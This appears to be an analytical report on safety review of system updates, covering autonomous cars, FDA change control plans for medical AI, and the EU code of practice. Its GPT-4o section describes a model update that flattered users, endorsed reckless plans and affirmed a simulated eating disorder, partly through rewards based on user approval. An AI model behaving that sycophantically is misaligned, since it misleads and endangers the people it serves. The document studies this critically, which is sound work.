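The team agreed in advance on the documents needed for each stage. The developers described their own components, including known limitations, tested them, and formally released them. Safety engineers checked this work against the safety requirements, an outside certification agency reviewed it, and a committee decided whether to proceed.

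Restrictions on the demonstration made up for some of the missing evidence. The team planned the routes around what each vehicle could do, controlled the traffic it might meet and kept people out of its path. Marshals beside the track could stop a vehicle by radio. The project had also developed an automatic "safe halt" function, but it was experimental, so the team did not count it as a safeguard and treated it as another possible cause of dangerous behaviour.

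The documents for the public demonstration came to about 700 pages per vehicle, so a system at an early stage can have extensive documentation. The documents could describe a new component's weaknesses, but the component would still lack the years of reliable service that a production part has.

Waymo cannot remove pedestrians from city streets, so it needs much stronger evidence that its cars drive safely. Its mileage limits reduce the expected number of collisions across the fleet, but they do not make an individual car any safer for a pedestrian crossing in front of it.

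Loba and colleagues leave open when a team should reconsider a release and when it can reuse an approved component elsewhere. They found that asking for too many documents delayed testing new functions, while asking for too few would defeat the purpose of the process. A team whose project ends with one demonstration can postpone these questions, but a company that regularly updates a fleet must answer them for every update.

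### Frequent releases and slow analysis

Many software companies work in short cycles of development, release and monitoring, a practice called DevOps. This can make automated cars safer because a company can quickly correct faults that appear on the road, but each correction could also introduce a new hazard. Nouri, who did the research with supervisors from Volvo Cars, uses the term "DevSafeOps" for doing the necessary safety work in every cycle.

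Each cycle should begin with an analysis of what the change affects. If engineers alter how the software recognises cyclists, for example, they have to find every requirement, hazard and test that relies on this recognition, including those for planning and braking. They can do this only if someone has recorded the links between the documents. Otherwise the team must repeat far more of the analysis than necessary or guess which parts to reopen.

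Nouri and colleagues used interviews and a systematic literature review to identify what slows this work down. They found that researchers had paid too little attention to the design phase, especially to ways of updating its documents quickly. Engineers can run simulated tests automatically on each new version, but hazard analyses and safety requirements are written mostly in ordinary language, which makes them harder to automate. The tests are therefore likely to be easier to keep current than the analysis, and a release could pass every test while its hazard list still described the previous version.

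Nouri proposes two ways to speed up the design phase. One is a version of STPA for projects where a car maker and several suppliers each develop part of the system. The other is to have a language model draft the hazard analysis and safety requirements. Nouri and colleagues built and evaluated a prototype that does this, and Nouri concludes that it could save time. Nouri also warns that language models can produce false statements.

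### Language models as hazard analysts

A larger trial supports that warning. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading language models on 3,000 hazard analysis cases from the car industry. The models had to describe hazards and assign each a risk class under ISO 26262. The class depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and whether the people involved could react in time to avoid the harm (controllability).

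The models often wrote plausible descriptions but were poor at assigning risk classes. The best macro-F1 score was 0.261, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 averages over the classes, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common one. The standard has five classes, including one for hazards that need no special measures. If the test used all five, random guessing would score about 0.2 at best, only slightly below the best model. Asking the models to reason step by step helped little and often made their risk classifications worse.

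Wu and colleagues attributed the main failures to the models omitting details that made a situation dangerous from their hazard descriptions and misjudging controllability in their risk assessments. A missing detail is hard to notice in a fluent description, so a reviewer needs to know the system well enough to supply it.

Controllability is also especially difficult to judge for a driverless car. The standard refers to people's reactions, but the car has no driver, and a passenger may be able to do very little. In the 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues say it is still under discussion how to count the vehicle's own ability to avoid harm. A language model might therefore help draft a list of hazards after an update, but experts would still have to check the situations and assign the risk classes themselves.

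### Judging its own evidence

Waymo chooses the criteria, sets the targets, collects the evidence and approves the release. The executives on its Safety Board may have a commercial interest in a launch. Outsiders cannot check the decision without seeing the targets and results.

On independence, Waymo replies in the 2023 paper that the people who write its safety case are led by certified safety experts who did not develop or run the evaluation methods. The owners of those methods check that the descriptions are accurate, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. The writers must also state each argument's limitations and explain why they rejected the alternatives. Favarò and colleagues defend this arrangement as a balance between outside best practice and knowledge of the company's processes, and they hope publishing the approach will invite criticism.

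These measures could expose a weak argument or an overconfident expert, but they do not remove the conflict of interest, because all the reviewers work for Waymo. UNICARagil used an outside certification agency. Loba and colleagues found its feedback very valuable, but warn that a favourable outside review should not be the only reason to approve a release. Waymo, by contrast, proposed to the US Department of Transportation in 2021 that regulation should begin with companies certifying their own safety cases.

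Outsiders can learn more once the cars are on the road. Waymo has published comparisons of its crash record with that of human drivers, including one covering 7.1 million driverless miles. Outsiders can use these figures to check the company's predictions for the fleet as a whole, but the figures combine many releases and provide little information about the rarest accidents. Favarò and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that reaching high confidence in these results would take years.

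Regulators can also intervene after an accident. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, after one of its cars ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The car braked but then moved off again, dragging the pedestrian. Nouri reports that investigators found no hardware or software failure. The car had misjudged where the pedestrian was and moved instead of staying where it was. An outside reviewer might not have predicted this sequence of events either, but could have asked before the release what the car would do after a collision if it lost track of a person.

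## Medical AI in the United States: updates approved in advance

Waymo approves its own releases, but a company that sells medical software in the United States often needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company must generally apply again before making any change that could significantly affect the software's safety or effectiveness. If the software learns from data, each retraining could require another application.

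A predetermined change control plan removes the need for some of these applications. The maker describes future modifications when it applies to sell the device, and FDA reviews them with the device, before the new versions exist. If FDA authorises both, the maker can later carry out those modifications without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

FDA proposed such plans for AI in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. The law covers every type of device, as FDA staff explained in a webinar. FDA gives detailed advice for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it issued as final guidance in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. In early 2026, it still listed the 2025 edition as the final version. The equivalent guidance for all devices, FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*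 (2024), was still a draft in May 2026. An international forum of regulators has since published its own guidance on plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

The FDA guidance is not binding, and a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But if a maker departs from an authorised plan, the FDA can treat the device as illegal to sell, and may seize it or go to court to stop its sale.

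### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. It also states how often the maker expects to update the device, whether the updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every customer will receive the same version. In the 2024 text, FDA recommends that the description contain a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another model of scanner, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The device's intended use must stay the same.

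The modification protocol explains how the maker will produce and test each change. It has four components:

- data management: how the maker will collect and label new data, and keep test cases separate from training cases
- retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what will prompt a retraining
- performance evaluation: the study design, the measures, and the results an update must achieve
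- update procedures: how the maker will install the update, inform users, revise the instructions and monitor the device afterwards

The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If they compared it only with the previous version, and each update were allowed to lose one percentage point of accuracy, the device could be ten points worse after ten updates without failing a test.

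When an update fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and not release the update. The maker may test again only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan. Without this rule, a maker could keep testing an update until it passed by luck. An inadequate model with a 5% chance of passing one test has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

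The impact assessment is the part closest to a hazard analysis. For each change, the maker compares the modified device with the original, considers the benefits and risks (including bias), and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them. Chemical companies look for such interactions after changes have accumulated, when they revalidate a plant's hazard study, but the device maker has to anticipate them. A good reason to keep the list short is that the number of pairs of changes grows quickly, from three pairs with three planned changes to 45 with ten.

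### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

One of FDA's examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The protocol requires the reduction to be statistically significant, and the sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the software detects) to stay within a set margin of the original device's.

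FDA does not prescribe the figures. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is two percentage points, so the maker has to show that the new sensitivity is at least 88%. The retrained model detects 895 of 1,000 emergencies in the test data, or 89.5%, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 87.6%, so the update fails. With the same detection rate in 2,000 emergencies, the lower end would be about 88.2%, and the update would pass. A plan therefore needs to specify the amount of test data as well as the margin.

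If the update passes, the maker revises the labelling, informs users and documents the change in its quality system. The maker does not need to submit a new application.

In FDA's second scenario, retraining leaves false alarms and sensitivity unchanged, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker would like to advertise this, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker must submit a new application before selling the device for that purpose.

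FDA works through similar pairs for other devices:

| Device | Change inside the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions for a doctor | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
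| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | A new function that detects a collapsed lung |

The ventilator example shows that a planned change can still fall outside the plan if the maker carries it out differently from how the plan describes. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new application. In any later application, the maker must summarise the updates it has already made, but FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. The quality of the original plan therefore matters a great deal.

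All these examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate the rules but provide no evidence of how well makers follow their plans or how patients fare after the updates.

### Which parts of a hazard analysis survive retraining

An update can pass every test in its plan and still leave the device's hazard analysis out of date. An STPA of a similar product can help show which parts might become outdated. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) uses STPA to analyse how a clinician works with a system that suggests a diagnosis from medical images. In the paper's control diagram, the system provides a diagnosis and a separate module explains it. The clinician checks the diagnosis, can ask for clarification and makes the final decision.

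The analysis lists 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. For example, the system may give a wrong diagnosis, the explanation may be unclear, or the clinician may accept the answer without checking it. A clinician may also ignore the system, which is unsafe when the system is right. The analysis leaves out data quality and algorithm failures, so it mainly covers what people do with the output.

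Retraining replaces the contents of one box in this diagram. If the screens, the inputs and the clinician's task stay the same, the entries divide roughly as follows:

| Part of the analysis | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Losses, such as harm to a patient or delayed treatment | Still valid |
| Control diagram | Still valid, once someone has confirmed that the workflow is unchanged |
| Unsafe control actions | Still valid as a list, but the model may have new abilities or new kinds of error to add |
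| Scenarios that explain the unsafe actions | Need review, because errors may affect different patients and explanations may look different |
| Safeguards, such as a warning about doubtful answers | Need new tests with the new model |
| Assumptions about how clinicians check the output | Need fresh observation of clinicians |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the original model misses 10 of every 100 melanomas and doctors catch 5 of those, so 5 patients go undiagnosed. The retrained model misses only 6, which is 40% fewer misses in testing. But doctors have come to trust it and now catch only 1 of the 6, so 5 patients still go undiagnosed. If doctors stopped checking completely, 6 patients would go undiagnosed, one more than with the original model.

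Reliance can also change for the better. Intensive care nurses who hear fewer false alarms may respond faster to the real ones. A test of the software alone would detect neither effect, so the maker would have to give clinicians past cases that include some of the model's known errors and measure how many of those errors they catch before and after the update.

Safeguards can be just as sensitive to the model. Hagiwara and colleagues propose a warning when different methods of explaining the model's answer disagree. They tried this on 40 images of moles and melanomas. One measure scores how much two methods highlight the same part of the image, from 0 to 1, with 0.4 or less counting as low agreement. The reported average was 0.13 with a variance of 0.01, so more than 80% of the images must have scored below 0.4. A warning based on this measure would appear for most patients, and doctors would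 probably learn to dismiss it. The case they use to illustrate a doubtful diagnosis scored 0.363, well above the average.

A second measure, which compares the medical concepts behind the answer, averaged 0.70 and might be more useful. Either threshold would need checking after each retraining, because a new model could shift all the scores. No clinicians took part in the study, so it does not show whether the warnings change how carefully anyone checks a diagnosis.

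The control diagram is also a useful test of whether a change belongs in a plan. A skin-lesion app for patients removes the doctor from the diagram, and an alarm that predicts instability gives nurses a new kind of output to act on. FDA requires a new application for both. But a change can be unsafe even if the diagram stays the same, as it did throughout the melanoma example.

### Unplanned changes and untested harms

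A plan can work only if the maker can specify the changes in advance. The patient monitor is a simple device with a narrow goal, yet in FDA's scenario retraining gives it an ability that nobody planned. The maker notices the new ability because it is valuable, but might miss an unplanned loss, such as slower detection in patients with a pacemaker, unless a test happened to cover it.

The tests must also detect serious harms, which an average can hide. Suppose 5% of the patients with real emergencies belong to a group for whom the monitor's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. If nothing else changes, overall sensitivity falls by 1.5 points, which is within the two-point margin.

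FDA recognizes this problem and asks for test data that represent the patients and generally come from different sites than the training data. It also asks how the maker will identify changes in performance for particular groups. Changes in small groups remain difficult to detect. In a test with 2,000 emergencies, a group that makes up 5% of them has only 100. At a sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error for that group is about six percentage points either way, so the maker could easily miss a moderate decline.

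Monitoring after the update can catch some of what the tests miss. FDA asks makers how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't count as formal adverse events, and whether they can return devices to an earlier version. Monitoring is harder when the software updates itself, or when each hospital has a version adapted to its own patients. FDA will consider both kinds of plan. It suggests clear limits on how far automatic updates may change the software, and for local versions it asks what local conditions justify the differences. However, a problem with one hospital's version may reveal little about the device at another.

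### Products built on another company's model

National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that many products with generative AI depend on another company's model, which that company may update after the medical device is on the market. This makes every part of a plan difficult. The device maker cannot describe a modification that its supplier has not announced. It does not control the training data or the retraining, and may be unable to find out whether the training data included its test cases. It can assess the impact of an update only by testing the new model from outside.

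Parts of the product other than the supplier's model can also change. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises an FDA discussion paper of 18 August 2026 that also lists the prompts, the way the product retrieves information, the guardrails and the user interface. A small edit to a prompt could alter the answers to thousands of questions, whereas engineers can measure how a new scanner affects the input.

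According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers it impractical to test every input a generative AI device might receive. It is exploring an assessment modelled on doctors' training. The maker would first test the device's knowledge, communication and safety behaviour without patients, then confirm that it works in realistic clinical conditions. The second stage could involve running the device alongside normal care without letting its output affect treatment.

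A device maker could try to control when its model changes, rather than leave this to the supplier, by staying with one version and switching only when a successor passes a fixed set of tests. This would work only while the supplier keeps the old version available. However, FDA recommends specific modifications, and "any later version that passes" is hardly specific. The tests would also reflect the old version's weaknesses. For example, a new model that drafts X-ray reports might find just as many abnormalities but describe doubtful ones with more confidence. A radiologist might then check those findings less carefully, and an accuracy test would miss the difference between the models.

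FDA has also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before such devices go on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that this monitoring may need to cover the supplier's model as well as the device. The discussion paper creates no requirements, and formal guidance is still to come. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products already in development that draft chest X-ray reports for a doctor to review. In 2026 both received a designation that helps promising devices through development and review but does not authorize their sale.

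### A mathematical boundary for updates

A plan relies on tests after each retraining. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, propose calculating in advance how far a model can change without breaking a stated requirement. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the current parameters are $\theta$, the method looks for a connected region $T$ around them in which every possible set of parameters $\theta'$ satisfies

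$$\mathbb{E}_{P(X,Y)}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta$$

Here $\phi$ scores the model's answer to a case $x$ whose correct answer is $y$, and lower scores are better. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the whole population of cases, and $\delta$ is the highest average that the developer will accept. If $\phi$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\delta$ is 0.1, every model in the region is right at least 90% of the time.

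The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer chooses the requirement and the limit.
2. An algorithm searches for a large region with a simple shape, such as a box that gives each parameter an allowed range.
3. The developer retrains the model on any data and by any training method.
4. If the new parameters fall outside the region, the method moves them to a nearby point inside it.

For example, if a parameter's allowed range is 0.45 to 0.58 and retraining sets it to 0.62, the method changes it to 0.58. The developer does not need to test the original requirement again, because the guarantee holds for the whole region. If there are several requirements, the parameters must stay where all the regions overlap. A device maker could use this to set a separate limit for each group of patients, so that an average would not hide a decline in performance for one group.

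Finding the largest possible region is computationally intractable, so the algorithm computes an approximation that may exclude many safe updates. A region containing only the current model would satisfy the definition but allow no updates. The method also estimates averages from a limited sample, so there is some probability that the guarantee is wrong. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate a bound on that probability.

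Even a correct guarantee covers only the chosen requirement and the original population of cases. It does not ensure that the model performs well on its new task, and it may fail if a hospital starts treating different patients. It also cannot cover doctors' reliance on the output, because that does not depend on the parameters alone. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best benchmark performance in experiments that included recognising handwritten digits and small photographs, classifying hate speech and adapting models to several languages. These tasks are very different from diagnosing patients in a hospital.

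The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so a maker could try it on a skin-lesion model it trained itself, but not on a supplier's model that it queries over the internet. The supplier could apply the method instead, but it would need to know which requirement matters for each customer's device and have suitable medical cases to check it.

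## GPT-4o in April 2025: an update that passed a light review

The maker of a medical device built on another company's model has to cope with updates whose effects even that company may not fully know. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days after the release began.

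*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an alarming example from Bloomberg. A user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Nearly everything known about the review comes from these two accounts, both published by the company that made the mistake. Willison (2025), in a blog entry with the same title as the second account, found the first thin and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

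### How OpenAI checked the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all focused on its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, with reward signals that score the model's answers on criteria such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model, and then put that model through a review.

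| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failure |
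| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour; only for potentially frontier models or, in the case of red teaming, risky new product features | OpenAI does not say whether it ran them |
| A/B test | A small number of users try the new version, and staff compare ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

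None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But that research was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had tests for deception and hallucination (invented facts), but used them more to track overall progress than to block a release.

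The expert testers did not name sycophancy as a problem either. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between acting on good test results and acting on unease that nobody could quantify. It released the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on a Thursday and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because the release was quick, the new version had reached all its users before anyone recognised the problem.

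### How small changes can add up

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

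A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose training gives each answer a total reward of

$$R = (1-w)P + wF$$

where *P* is the score from the main signal, *F* is the score from user feedback and *w* is the weight of the feedback. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
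|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (before the update) | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 (either of two changes alone) | 0.70 | 0.675 |
| 0.30 (both changes together) | 0.68 | 0.69 |

An engineer who tested either change alone would find that the honest answer still scored higher. With both changes, training starts to favour flattery. The numbers are invented and real training is far more complicated, but the example shows why the size of an adjustment doesn't reliably predict its effect. A change of 0.05 in the weight can matter very little or reverse the preferred answer, depending on how close the two scores were. For much the same reason, FDA asks medical device makers to assess the combined effect of planned changes.

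Interaction between changes only partly explains the failure, because OpenAI also tested the combined model. The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal. If training teaches a model to earn approval, its approval ratings will probably rise whether or not its answers improve. In the first account, OpenAI admits to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A user might give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls their business plan brilliant, and that rating would still count in the model's favour if they regretted the investment a year later.

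### What a sycophancy test might have needed

OpenAI does not say in either account how much more sycophantic the new version was. Staff could fairly easily have run a basic comparison by giving both versions the same messages, each containing a false belief or a reckless plan, and counting how often each version endorsed it.

Suppose the old version endorsed 10% of the messages and the new one 15%. With about 700 messages per version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 1.5%, it would need nearly 8,000 messages per version. The smaller increase could still matter for a product as popular as ChatGPT. If every weekly user sent one such message, it would mean 2.5 million more bad endorsements a week.

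Such a test would have to include some people who ask for encouragement and should get it, because otherwise a model that contradicted everyone would pass. It would also have to include long conversations, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

### Apparent size and depth of review

OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it proactively. The company reserved its heaviest checks for potentially frontier models and risky new features, and it publicly described its safety testing only for big launches. The depth of review therefore depended on how large a change the release appeared to be. A personality update to a model almost a year old looked small, but it affected how the model responded to people asking for advice about their lives.

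A more extensive version of the same review might also have missed the problem. Red teamers look for ways to provoke harmful behaviour, and frontier-risk tests measure help with weapons and cyberattacks, so both could miss a model's praise for ordinary users' bad ideas. OpenAI needed a different kind of test more than a longer review. The check that took the least effort, having an experienced member of staff talk with the model, came closest to finding the fault.

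This is easier to see in hindsight. Testers may have had similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out well. OpenAI does not say how often that happened, so nobody outside the company can tell how many good updates it would delay by acting on every doubt.

OpenAI announced several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was indirect or qualitative.
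- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give spot checks more weight in the final decision.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version before release.
- It would announce small updates as well as large ones, and explain their known limitations.

It also planned to change how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more, and to adjust its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy. These measures address the faults OpenAI identified, but they do not set how strong testers' doubts must be to stop a release. That decision still depends on the judgement of people who may be under pressure to release.

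One of OpenAI's conclusions was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, this would mean a full review of every update, which few companies could manage at OpenAI's pace. Companies need a rule for deciding which updates require a full review.

### The European rules for a new review

The European Union published such a rule on 10 July 2025, less than three months after the GPT-4o update. The rule is part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. Both were still true in September 2026, when the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI had signed only the chapter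 on safety and security.

The underlying legal duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to enforce them from 2 August 2026, as explained in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. For models already on the market, such as GPT-4o, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

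The rules on new reviews are in the code's safety chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They cover models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, although the experts who led the drafting had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. Scrutiny and documentation should be proportionate to the risk.

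A full assessment has four steps:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks from the model.
2. It analyses each one with tests, scenarios and estimates of probability and severity.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

The company must complete this before it puts the model on the market, and must normally involve outside evaluators. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

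Between full assessments, the company runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it sets in advance. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training computation, a development stage, or the opening of the model to more users or new tools. If the results are worrying, or if monitoring or incident reports reveal a problem, the company must extend the assessment or carry out a full one.

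Before release, the company also sends the EU's AI Office a model report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The Codex hazard analysis rated the model's weapons hazard "improbable" without listing conditions that would prompt a review of that rating.

Under the chapter, the company must update the report and carry out a new full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its explanation. The examples include:

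- one of the listed conditions has come about
- the model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, for instance through further training after the initial stage
- people are using the model in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate

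When the company itself is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. Each update to the report needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

### Lighter treatment for similar models

A company can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one it has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it can put most of its effort into the largest.

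The company has to compare the new model with the reference model and show that three conditions hold for each systemic risk. First, the company must foresee no materially different way for the risk to cause harm. Second, the new model must score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases. Third, the company must know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater. A model that meets these conditions doesn't need outside evaluators.

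This works well for a smaller model that can do less than a larger one. It works less well for a new version with the same abilities but different tendencies, because the required scores measure only abilities. The condition on tendencies also depends on what the company knows, and a company that has never measured a tendency will know little about how it has changed. The chapter calls for a wide safety margin when information is missing, but someone first has to realise that it is missing.

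### Would the European rules have caught the update?

The answers below are written as if the code had applied to GPT-4o in April 2025. They are one interpretation of its wording, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission is responsible for them.

| Possible trigger | Would it have led to a full assessment before release? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own trigger points | Probably not | A small update might not reach a computation threshold. A check at every release would have included only the tests that OpenAI had chosen. |
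| Changed tendencies after further training | It should have, but probably would not | The tendency did change, but OpenAI had only its testers' vague doubts as evidence. |
| Changed use | Possibly | People had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. |
| Serious incident or near miss | No | The clearest evidence came from users after the release. |
| Six-monthly report | Only by coincidence | The date might have fallen before or after the update. |

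The trigger for changed tendencies has the wording that best fits the case. It mentions further training, which is how OpenAI produced the update. But the trigger applies only if a company has reasonable grounds to think that the change is material, and here the evidence would have had to come from the test that did not exist.

The trigger for changed use might have worked better. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A reviewer who asked in early 2025 what had changed since the last assessment could have noticed this shift without testing the new version. The reviewer would then have asked how the model treats people who are vulnerable or about to make a bad decision.

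Even then, sycophancy might have fallen outside the assessment. The chapter lists four systemic risks that every company must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, which does not fit unintended flattery well. Companies must also consider other risks, including those to public mental health, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced abilities, and a fairly weak model can also flatter people.

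Companies' own safety policies have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores reflect written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

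OpenAI might also have argued that the update was "similarly safe or safer" compared with the version it replaced. The old version could have served as the reference model, because it was on the market before the chapter appeared and OpenAI knew it thoroughly. If the new version had scored no higher on tests of dangerous abilities, only the testers' doubts would have counted against it.

The time required would have been another reason to avoid a full assessment. Five updates in about a year is roughly one every ten weeks. If each needed 20 business days of new evaluations, testing would take about 40% of the time between updates. Reusing old results would reduce that share, but a company would still have an incentive to decide that a change was not material.

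### Reviews after events and reviews on fixed dates

Anthropic's 2025 policy combined both kinds of trigger. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), it required full testing after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" reviewed the results. Anthropic has since replaced these rules with a policy built around periodic risk reports.

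The 2025 rule included a six-month limit because small changes accumulate. If OpenAI had tested GPT-4o in full at its launch in May 2024 and every six months afterwards, the second repeat would have been due in May 2025, a few weeks after the sycophantic update. The tests would also have needed to cover sycophancy, but Anthropic's tests focused on deliberate attackers and dangerous abilities.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to keep estimates of AI risk up to date. The experts did not agree on how often to update, but they generally thought that new evidence, and not only the calendar, should prompt updates. Such evidence would include the release of a much more capable model, a new type of attack, a surprising test result or the failure of a core assumption. Analysts who update only on fixed dates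 may fall behind when things change quickly and waste effort when nothing has changed.

The workshop was about models of catastrophic risk, such as estimates of how much AI helps a cyberattacker, rather than release approvals. Its reasoning still applies to GPT-4o, since a six-monthly review would not have helped users in the days after a bad update. The participants also proposed recording the assumption behind each estimate, the evidence for it, and the analysts' confidence in it. A release team could do the same. In 2024, OpenAI could usefully have recorded the assumption that users mostly ask for facts and help with work, then checked it against how people were using ChatGPT.

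Event-based review depends on someone recognising the event. OpenAI's staff did not recognise the change in GPT-4o before they released it, and people at chemical sites have overlooked gradual changes for decades. A scheduled review has to take place even if nobody has noticed a change. Stelling and colleagues also point out that changes outside a model can make its safeguards inadequate even if its abilities stay the same, for example when attackers find a new method or someone builds better software around the model.

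Fixed dates are also easier to enforce, because an outsider can see whether a report is late but can hardly tell whether a company had "reasonable grounds" to reopen one. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" even for serious steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept a commitment.

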